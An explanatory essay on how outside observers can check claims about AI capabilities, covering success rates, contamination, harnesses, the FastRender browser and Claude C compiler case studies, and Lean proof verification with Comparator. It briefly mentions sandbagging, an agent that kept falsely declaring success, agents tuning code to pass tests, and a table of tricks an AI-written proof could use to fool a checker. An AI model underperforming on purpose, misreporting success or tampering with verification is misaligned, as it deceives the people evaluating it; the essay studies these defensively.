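# Checking claims about what AI systems can do without using the systems yourself

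## Kinds of claim, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and then produces new text, including computer code and mathematical proofs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models, and people disagree sharply about what the models can do. For example, a company announces that its model solved a research problem, a programmer writes that the model doubled her speed, and a critic replies that it cannot reason at all. Many readers of these claims have never used the model. Often they could not settle the matter by trying it, because the company has not released it or because they would learn little from a few afternoons of use about a claim that covers thousands of cases.

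An outside observer is someone who judges a claim about an AI system without running the system or having privileged access to it. The methods for doing this are young, as are those of professionals who do have access. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge". It is fairly settled, though, that evidence bears on a particular claim and that stronger claims need more evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper about what follows from test scores, treats this as shared ground. An outside observer therefore has to begin by working out which claim is being made.

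### One example, several claims

Suppose a company says that its model repairs software faults and, as an example, publishes the model's patch (a short code change) for a free calendar program that showed the wrong weekday after 29 February. People might then make five different claims: that the model repaired this fault, that it repairs three in four such faults, that it does so without help for $2 each, that engineers who use it get more done, and, from critics, that it cannot repair faults spread over several files.

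The claim that the model repaired the calendar is an existence claim, meaning a claim that a system did something at least once. One valid output is enough to prove it. Anyone can run the calendar before and after the patch and check the weekday it gives for the first of March. If the weekday was wrong and is now right, and nothing else broke, then the repair worked, however often the model fails elsewhere.

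Even a perfect patch does not show who wrote it, so an observer who has only the code must take someone's word that the model did. The model may also have copied the repair from its training data. Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or a problem's solution, in that data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a milder form, where the model has trained on many tasks of the same type, from a severe one, where it has trained on the test items themselves or near-duplicates. Outsiders can rarely rule out either. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) points out that companies keep much of the training data private and offer no tool for searching it, and that a search could miss a known solution if it appears in different wording or another language.

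The claim "three faults in four" needs a different kind of evidence. It is a success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and outsiders seldom see the number of attempts. Suppose the company publishes thirty good patches. The model's success rate is 75% if it attempted forty faults and 1% if it attempted 3,000, but the patches look the same in both cases. Guessing the rate from the patches alone introduces selection bias, an error that arises because the cases one sees are not typical of all cases. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point about AI in mathematics in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

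Even a full list of attempts reflects someone's choices about which faults to include and whether a repair on the fifth try counts as a success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. These two figures move far apart as the number of attempts grows.

The finished patch shows little about whether the model worked alone or how much the work cost. An engineer may have told the model which file to open, or thrown away nine bad patches and kept the tenth. The observer needs a record of the process: the instructions, the model's steps, the points where a person stepped in, and the bill. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* for trying AI systems on long and messy real-world tasks,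 want testers to keep such a record routinely. They would let a person help with an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, provided the testers write down when, why and how. Without those notes, they warn, a headline result can overstate how much the system did by itself. The transcript of one conversation may not be enough either, since, as Mossel notes, many systems carry over summaries from earlier chats.

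An outsider also needs the number of attempts to work out the cost per repair. At $2 an attempt, thirty repairs cost about $2.67 each if they took forty attempts, but $200 each if they took 3,000, not counting the pay of the engineer who sorted the good patches from the bad.

A productivity claim is a claim about how much more or faster people produce with AI than they would without it. Such claims are hard to check because nobody can observe the same engineers in the same week both with the model and without it. If a team repairs twelve faults a week with the model, it might have repaired eight without it, or fifteen. If it repaired eight a week last year, the rise could come from the model, from two new colleagues, or from a run of easy faults. Checking the claim requires a comparison with similar people doing similar work without AI, and the comparison is most convincing when people are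 given the tool at random. The result also depends on what the comparison group uses instead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, uses the name "human uplift studies" for research that compares people who have AI with people who have some status quo, such as an internet search. A given gain is harder to achieve over a search engine than over a blank screen.

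A model's success rate alone does not determine whether it makes a team more productive. A model that repairs three faults in four could slow a team down if finding the failed repairs takes longer than doing the work by hand, while one that fails half the time could speed the team up if its bad patches are easy to spot.

### Why failures do not prove inability

Now the critic gives the model fifty faults that each spread over several files, and the model repairs none. These failures suggest that the model can't repair such faults, but they don't prove it.

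But the critic tested the model together with the software around it. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To open files, run a program and try again after an error, it needs a harness (some researchers say "scaffold"), which is software that gives the model tools, instructions, retries and a budget. Anthropic says that anyone who evaluates an "agent", meaning a model that acts through such software, is evaluating the harness and the model together. The fifty failures may therefore have come from the model or the harness.

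They may also reflect how hard the critic tried. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that tests without good elicitation can badly misestimate what a model can do. The usual error is to miss an ability that the model doesn't show under default settings. Careless elicitation can also overestimate a model's ability if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they later use for scoring.

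*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which a score can fall below true ability. The harness may lack a tool the task requires, or its instructions may conflict with the test's own. The grader may reject a correct answer on a technicality or count a refusal as a failure. The run may exhaust its budget or time limit. The model may also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic advises engineers that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most often broken. Anthropic sells such models, so one might discount the advice a little, but its suggested remedy, writing a reference solution and confirming that the grader accepts it, favours nobody. A critic who had done that for all fifty faults would have a much better case.

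If a model repairs none of the fifty faults in a test, the critic can say that it failed on those faults with that harness and budget, but not that it cannot repair such faults. The narrower finding is useful to anyone who plans to use the model in that way, and enough failures in a fair test limit how often it plausibly succeeds under those conditions. However, a single valid repair with a better harness or ten times the budget would refute the claim that the model cannot do it.

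One success proves an existence claim such as "Our model can repair software", but if the claim has no rate or conditions attached, no number of failures can refute it. A reader learns more from "Our model repairs three in four of the faults on this list, for $2 each", because that claim could turn out to be false. Mossel argues, partly for this reason, that many published claims about reasoning by language models fail the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientific statement must be open to disproof.

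A mathematical proof can sometimes establish that a system cannot do something, which failed attempts cannot, but it applies only to the set-up that the theorem describes. Nwadike and colleagues review theoretical work on transformers, the network design behind most language models. In a single pass through the network, a transformer is not expected to handle, in general, computations that need more steps as the input gets longer. If the same network can write down intermediate steps and read them back, the limit in the idealized case depends on how many steps it may write. Someone who quoted only the single-pass result would therefore be wrong about models as people now run them.

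### What outsiders can obtain

Six sorts of evidence reach people who do not have the system. The table gives each as it might look for the calendar model.

| Evidence | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs | The patch and the calendar's code | Who wrote the patch, and how many attempts failed |
| Logs | A step-by-step record of one repair, with its cost | The runs that nobody published |
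| Independent test scores | A university picks 200 faults and counts the repairs | Whether those faults resemble ordinary work, and whether a better harness would do more |
| Experiments | Chance decides which engineers may use the model | Whether the result holds for other people, other work or newer models |
| Public statistics | Counts of faults closed in public projects, before and after the model's release | What caused any change |
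| Testimony | An engineer's account of a month with the model | How typical the month was, and what would have happened without the model |

A published output is anything a system produced that others can inspect, such as code, a proof or a paper. It is the easiest evidence to get, but it shows the least about how the system worked. Logs can show more. An agent might repair the calendar by working out the leap-year rule or by finding the finished patch in a later version of the project's own files, and a test that checks only the result would pass both. Kirgis and colleagues argue that for this reason nobody can trust agent scores without looking at the logs. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that the transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that no single pass through them is sure to catch everything important.

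With independent scores, the company doesn't choose the examples, but people can still infer too much from the results. A score of 60% on the university's 200 faults is good evidence of how the model does on those faults, fair evidence of how it does on similar ones, and weak evidence that it "understands software". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a lesson from the theory of educational and psychological testing: the more abstract the conclusion, the more conditions must hold for the score to support it.

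Testimony includes self-reports, in which a person or company states what AI did for them without outside measurement. Companies have an interest in what they report, and users have imperfect memories. But there may be little other evidence about an unreleased model, and testimony that comes with something checkable, such as a software patch, is much stronger evidence than testimony alone.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

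At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole silently worked out 2 to the 67th power minus 1 on a blackboard. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand and got the same number. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that the number was not prime, but they did not know its factors. Cole later said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience checked them within the hour, without needing to know how he had found them.

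Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI generator is tolerable where checking is far easier than generating. The same asymmetry helps outside observers, who can check an output without access to the system that produced it, provided they have a way to check it.

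This applies directly to software. An observer might download the calendar's source code, compile it (translate it into a form that a computer can run) and try some dates. This lets her inspect the output of the AI that wrote the patch without running the AI itself. She needs no account with the company, and she would check a patch from a human stranger in the same way.

Some outputs are harder to check than others. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as doing the sum. Some things take more work to check than to produce, such as an essay full of factual statements, or the claim that a new diet is healthy, which takes a moment to make and years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. A good set of automatic tests makes a software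 patch quick to judge, although somebody has to write the tests first. Mathematicians can write a formal proof, in which a program such as Lean can check every step.

How much work checking takes also depends on the claim. If a reader reports that the patched calendar fails in 2100, which is not a leap year, anybody can confirm it in a minute. Confirming that the patch works for every date and opens no security hole requires ruling out every possible failure, which may take longer than writing the patch did.

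### Repeating a result

Rates and productivity gains cannot be checked by running them on a laptop, so the natural check is to repeat the test. Reproduction means running the same test again, with the same model, the same forty faults and the same harness, to see whether the reported result returns. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, models or participants, such as forty fresh faults or a different team of engineers. The distinction follows the National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which summarises a US committee's attempt to standardise the two words.

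The attempt has only partly worked. Miceli (2019), in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research*, notes that some fields use the two words as synonyms and others give them opposite meanings. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, use "replicability" for outsiders' ability to recheck the analysis of a published log, which is closer to reproduction under the committee's definitions. Looking at what the researchers repeated is safer than relying on the word they chose.

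Neither kind of repetition settles a claim on its own. The National Academies committee cautioned that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that one failed replication does not conclusively refute it. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so a faithful reproduction of thirty repairs in forty might yield twenty-eight. Companies also keep updating their models, and Mossel observes that even the original team may therefore be unable to reproduce its own experiment. If a replication uses a newer model and that model repairs the critic's fifty faults, the critic may still have been right about the old one.

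## Building and testing software that an AI wrote

Programmers usually publish software as a repository, a folder of source code and a record of every change to it. If a company publishes the repository of a program that its AI wrote, an outsider can start by reading the list of dependencies (other people's code that the program uses), the history of commits (the recorded changes), and the results of the automated builds that many projects run after each commit. She can then build the program on a clean machine, run it, and compare it with an established program that does the same job. Outsiders took most of these steps with two programs from early 2026, a web browser and a compiler.

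### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* by Wilson Lin, one of its engineers. Lin described setting hundreds of AI agents to work on "building a web browser from scratch". The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, which Cursor put online as FastRender. Lin wrote of "meaningful progress" and showed the browser on screen.

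Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made a bolder claim on social media. He wrote, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," according to *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Briefly's summary of a press report. GPT-5.2 is an OpenAI model. Truell called the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, "from-scratch" and said it included "a custom JS VM", meaning its own engine for running JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. He also wrote that the browser "kind of works". His post had over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

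**Dependencies.** FastRender is written in Rust, a programming language whose projects list their dependencies in a short text file. On the forum Hacker News, the user nindalf pointed out that FastRender's file included html5ever and cssparser, which parse HTML and CSS, and rquickjs, which connects a program to an existing JavaScript engine. Because html5ever and cssparser belong to Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla began, nindalf concluded that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps".

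A dependency list can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show how much of the work the borrowed code does. Finding that out requires reading the source. Taffy's author, whose library arranges the boxes on a page, replied to nindalf that FastRender used Taffy for two layout methods, and that FastRender's code for the older methods seemed to be custom, similar to Servo's but not the same. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, said the agents were also developing the text handling, the painting and much else themselves.

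The list did show that the browser engine wasn't written "from scratch" in the ordinary sense. Lin later largely conceded this in *Towards self-driving codebases* and attributed it to instructions that hadn't specified which libraries the agents should avoid. That left a smaller claim, that agents had written large parts of a browser engine and used existing libraries for some others.

**Commits, automated builds and a clean build.** On 16 January, a programmer known as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that recent automated builds had failed and that changes had gone in anyway. embedding-shapes found that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and concluded that the program had seemingly never been able to build.

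The 34 errors show that the version online that day did not work. embedding-shapes admitted that Cursor had never said outright that it did, but complained that Cursor's post implied success without giving build instructions or naming a version that worked. embedding-shapes proposed that if someone claims to have built a browser, it should at least compile and display a trivial page.

The 100 commits, out of nearly 30,000 in the whole project, are weaker evidence than they seem. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, according to Lin, so it could have made all 100 in six minutes. Cursor had also deliberately let the agents commit code with small errors. Lin explained in Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that requiring every version to compile slowed the work, and that other agents usually fixed the errors a few commits later. Versions that compiled may therefore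 have been rare, but a sample of commits spread over the whole week would have been a much better test of whether there were none. Cursor could have made the search unnecessary by naming a commit that compiled.

Lin soon merged a newer snapshot that he said fixed the builds, and Cursor added instructions. On 19 January the programmer Simon Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, although a closing quotation mark was repeated several times. He took these obvious glitches as a sign that the program wasn't just wrapping an existing engine.

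This settled the existence claim, because the code produced a browser that displayed real pages. That result also met the standard embedding-shapes had set. It did not change the fact that the version from three days earlier had failed to compile, and it did not show who had repaired the code. nindalf said Lin had fixed the compilation by hand, whereas wilsonzlin described the new version as a later snapshot of the system's own progress.

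Running the program also showed that the "custom JS VM" wasn't yet doing anything for users. One commenter had found two JavaScript engines in the source, the borrowed one and a custom one, and Lin said the custom one included a copy of a parser he had been writing as a personal project. But when another commenter opened a standard test page in the official build, nindalf observed that no JavaScript was running. Lin told Willison that the agents had switched JavaScript off while they were still working on the engine.

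A screenshot of an AI-written program can be compared with the output of established programs. Taffy's author noted that two other browser engines, Servo and Blitz, lay out Google's home page better than FastRender did in its published screenshot, though Cursor had not claimed to match other browsers. Some faults don't appear in screenshots. A Servo maintainer, polyglotfacto, read the code that orders the browser's tasks and found that it departed from the web standard.

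The Software Improvement Group, a firm that sells code analysis, rated FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability in *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). This is among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and it estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The firm also estimates that a codebase of FastRender's size represents about 110 person-years of work. It calculates this from the number of lines of code at average rates, so the figure would be just as high if most of the lines were unnecessary.

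embedding-shapes soon gave a reason to suspect that many of them were. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, the critic announced a browser made in three days under strict rules: no third-party Rust libraries, support for Linux, Windows and macOS, and the ability to display some websites. One person had directed one agent, which embedding-shape identified as OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2, the same model that Cursor had used. The result was about 20,000 lines long. Willison ran it on his blog and found everything in the right place except for one missing image.

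The small browser suggested that building a browser doesn't require a huge number of agents. Willison had been excited about FastRender because it seemed to be the first real case of thousands of agents doing something that "couldn't be achieved in another way", as he wrote in a reply to Imustaskforhelp. But Cursor's agents were also attempting a JavaScript engine, and nobody tested both browsers on the same set of pages. The small browser also isn't evidence about whether agents can work unattended for a week, since a skilled engineer steered its development throughout.

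### Claude's C compiler

GCC, a free compiler that thousands of people have worked on since 1987, is the usual standard for judging compilers for the C language. Compiling a program takes several stages. The compiler proper turns C into assembly language, a written form of the processor's instructions. An assembler turns that into machine code, and a linker joins the resulting files into one program.

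In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in model fees. He wrote that the compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families and compile large programs such as the database SQLite.

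Carlini also listed the compiler's limitations. It relied on GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker were "still somewhat buggy", and the demonstration video used GCC's. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produced even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

Dependencies were simple this time because the compiler uses only Rust's standard library. Building and running it was harder. Within hours of release, a user reported that the "hello world" example in the project's instructions failed on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler didn't look in the right place for standard files. Others got it working. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, a blogger's test on a rented cloud machine, found that it handled a wide range of C features correctly, including awkward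 cases in decimal arithmetic.

The same blogger then tried six deliberately broken programs. GCC flagged problems in all six, while Claude's compiler flagged only two. For example, it gave no warning about a line that stores text in a variable meant for whole numbers. Compiling SQLite would not have exposed this weakness, because finished software rarely contains such mistakes.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison by another blogger, tested the claim that Claude's compiler could compile the Linux kernel. The compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the linking stage then failed with 40,784 errors and did not produce a kernel. The tester concluded that the claim "needs a footnote".

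Anthropic's post already contained the footnote, and the tester's setup differed from Anthropic's. The tester used GCC for the 16-bit code and the hand-written assembly files. Under the published settings, Claude's compiler handled the rest, apparently with its own assembler, whereas Anthropic's demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker. The errors came from malformed tables of addresses and symbols in the compiled files. A buggy assembler could cause this kind of fault, but the tester did not isolate it.

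The test therefore shows that Claude's compiler could not build this kernel with only the help it got here. The claim that it can do so with GCC's assembler and linker still stands. Testing that would mean switching both on and then trying to boot the result. A reader who saw only Carlini's opening statement that the compiler "can build Linux 6.9" would hardly have guessed how much of GCC the demonstration involved. Carlini also said that Claude would keep changing the code, and the tester's instructions download the current version, so two people who follow them a week apart may be testing different compilers.

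*CCC vs GCC* ran the same 42 database operations on two copies of SQLite, one built with each compiler. Both copies gave the same answers, but one took 737 times as long. The table shows the total running times and the times for four of the operations.

| Work | GCC without optimization | Claude's compiler | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 operations | 10.3 seconds | 2 hours 6 minutes | 737 times |
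| Find rows whose value is absent from a second table | 0.047 seconds | 7,432 seconds | 158,129 times |
| Join two tables and group the result | 0.002 seconds | 52.5 seconds | 26,235 times |
| Group and sort one table | 1.218 seconds | 8.39 seconds | 6.9 times |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 seconds | 0.113 seconds | 1.7 times |

The figure of 737 is calculated correctly, but it mostly reflects a single query, which took 7,432 seconds of the total 2 hours 6 minutes (about 7,560 seconds). Without that query, Claude's version needs about 128 seconds and GCC's about 10.25, a slowdown of roughly 12 times. The tester gives the total only to the minute, so the true ratio could be a few points higher or lower.

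The tester's explanation of that query doesn't work. The tester supposes that SQLite scans about 10,000 rows of the second table for each of some 100,000 rows, which makes a billion steps. Claude's compiler uses the processor's fast internal storage badly, so each step takes about 4 times as long, and fetching the bulkier program's instructions from memory slows it by another factor of 2 or 3. The tester writes that over a billion steps this adds up to a factor of 158,000.

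If both programs take the same number of steps and each step is 12 times slower in one of them, the whole query is 12 times slower, whether it takes ten steps or a billion. The per-step explanation fits the rest of the benchmark quite well, but it leaves a factor of about 13,000 unexplained in the query it was meant to explain.

GCC's version cannot have taken a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, because that would be about 21 billion steps a second, and a processor core completes only a few billion clock cycles a second. With 100,000 rows, it spent about half a microsecond on each, which is enough time to look up one value in an index but not to read 10,000 rows. The two programs were probably doing different work. If so, Claude's compiler may have mistranslated something in SQLite in a way that made it much slower without changing the answer, and the tester's verdict of "functionally correct"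 would be too generous. Counting the steps each version takes would show whether they did the same work.

Other measurements also suggest that 737 is untypical. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is written as satirical revolutionary propaganda, but its benchmarks are real. It tested the compiler on eight C programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard collection for comparing processors. On average, performance was somewhat more than 70% lower than with GCC, so the programs took over three times as long. In the best case it was less than 35% lower. These results agree with Carlini's own warning that the compiler's output was slow. One of the eight programs crashed every time on an Arm processor, whereas *CCC vs GCC* reported no crashes.

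**An expert reads the code.** Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, went through the repository's history and design documents. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) judged the compiler "a competent textbook implementation", something a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He saw nothing novel in it. Several design choices suggested to him that the agents had focused on passing their tests and neglected more general solutions, so he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those tests. He thought its list of reported bugs supported this.

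Lattner's reading also bears on contamination. Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while it worked. But Claude had learned from existing compilers before the project began. Lattner thinks the code of GCC and of LLVM, another major compiler project, is clearly in the training data, and he mentions observers who found passages that closely resemble existing files. He doesn't object to this, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. For an outside observer, the compiler is good evidence that the model could assemble known techniques into a large working system, but poor evidence that it could design a new kind of compiler.

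### What a repository does not show

It is hard to tell from the finished code of Claude's compiler how much a person contributed. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he says most of his effort went into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. At one point all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug in the kernel, overwriting one another's fixes. He solved this by writing a test program that compiled most of the kernel, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug. The project might have stalled without that idea. At Cursor, nobody could steer the agents during a run, but Lin and his colleagues rewrote the instructions between runs as they saw what went wrong.

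The files in a repository can give a false impression of how the software was built. embedding-shapes put a set of web standards in the folder of the one-agent browser, so a reader could assume that the agent had consulted them. But embedding-shapes wrote in a reply to hedgehog that, judging by the session logs, the agent never did.

Discarded attempts are also missing. Lin describes a single agent that lost track of the browser project and kept declaring success, and an early version whose design could not grow into a full browser. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier Claude models, and the best of them produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Readers know about these failures only because the two engineers mentioned them. Neither gives a full count of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

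The reported costs are also incomplete. Carlini's $20,000 figure leaves out his own time and the attempts with earlier models. Cursor disclosed "trillions of tokens" but no price. The Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices, but says the exact cost is unknown. An impressive repository can't support a productivity claim unless readers also know the full cost and what the same people would otherwise have built.

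A repository also can't show what the same model would have done with better direction. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, but new features kept breaking old ones, and he concluded that it had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. He may be right, but he was judging from his own harness and tests. According to Lin, Cursor corrected FastRender's use of borrowed libraries in a later run by listing the libraries the agents must not use. Before that, the borrowing had also looked like a sign of what the agents could not write.

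## Checking proofs and whether they are new

A mathematical proof has to hold in every case, whereas running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tries. A single error can ruin a proof, and finding that error in a long paper can take specialists months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a recent example. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and an expert had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it and had written to Vakil about them.

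### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spares readers most of this work, because a program checks every step against the rules of logic and a short list of axioms (statements that mathematicians accept without proof). Writing one by hand is slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack balls, took some 20 work-years. AI has sped this up. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its system had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

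Lean is the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians. A Lean file states a theorem and then gives its proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the steps and accepts or rejects them. Proofs usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems whose definitions human experts have vetted.

The kernel applies the same rules whether a student or an unreleased model wrote the proof, so an outside observer needs only the proof's files, a copy of Lean and a large enough computer to check it. The computer can be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he refused to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary use of a machine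 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A theorem's statement can be wrong even when the code compiles, and Buzzard gives a two-line example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version leaves out "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false. It still compiles because it is a well-formed statement, though any proof of it would fail.

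### What Comparator guards against

Compiling a Lean file is a weak test of a proof written by an AI, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and change how Lean interprets what follows. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends checking all of them with Comparator, a tool maintained by the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean.

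The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes two files. The person who wants to be convinced writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. The person or company with the proof supplies a solution file, which states the same theorem and proves it. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the results as plain data. It then compares the two statements, checks which axioms the proof uses, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

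In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator to grade AI systems on unsolved problems. These are the main tricks they say it defeats.

| Trick | How it would work | What Comparator does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed statement | The file proves a theorem that only resembles the conjecture | Requires the statement to be identical to the challenge |
| Redefined term | The file gives "prime number" a new meaning that makes the conjecture trivial | Compares every definition on which the statement depends |
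| Added axiom | The file assumes the conjecture, or leaves a gap that Lean treats as an assumption | Permits only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Bypassed kernel | The file switches off the kernel's check or inserts a theorem behind its back | Replays the entire proof through the kernel |
| Malicious code | The file runs a program during compilation that tampers with the verdict | Compiles in the sandbox and reaches the verdict outside it |

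Comparator has a known loophole when the challenge leaves a blank for the solver to fill in. Suppose the challenge is to prove that a conjecture is equivalent to X, where the solver is meant to replace X with "true" or "false". A solver could replace X with the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one line. That proof passes every check, so the documentation requires a further reviewer, possibly a human, for such challenges.

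### What still has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on Comparator must still trust Comparator itself, its sandbox and the kernel. In July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, which let the file prove a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report, but according to the release note for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the exploit worked even with Comparator.

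The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof again with a kernel someone else wrote. Kumar's file also got past one such kernel, nanoda. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down, and knows of no case where a separate checker caught a false proof that the main one had accepted. de Moura replies that the file had to exploit two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the file. Both may be right, since the record Paulson describes is short and finding two bugs is harder than finding one.

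Lean's developers have since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out mistakes in the checking algorithm but not in the compiler that turns con-leche into a program, so there is also a version in another programming language with a different compiler. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

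A misworded statement is a more common danger, and adding kernels doesn't help to catch it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 minus 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the equation in the conjecture with a condition that uses such a subtraction. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upwards, although they add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked. All six kernels in the test accepted the proof.

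An expert would spot the problem in a statement that short, but some statements need thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that the company Axiom recently formalized with AI. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library that an AI wrote, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He writes that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. A working proof is some evidence, since a careless definition usually makes a true theorem false, but it would not reveal a definition that made the theorem easier to prove.

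The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI published in October 2026. In one, the paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it did.

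Even when the Lean code states the right theorem, it may prove it differently from the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's September proof that the equations for fluid motion can "blow up", meaning they can predict infinite speeds. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI translating a proof into Lean only has to produce something that compiles, so it may repair or replace a faulty argument. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

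### Correct but not new

Lean accepts a correct proof whether it is new or was published in 1981, so someone has to search the literature to find out whether the result is new. Mistaken claims that a result was new have embarrassed AI companies more than errors in the proofs have.

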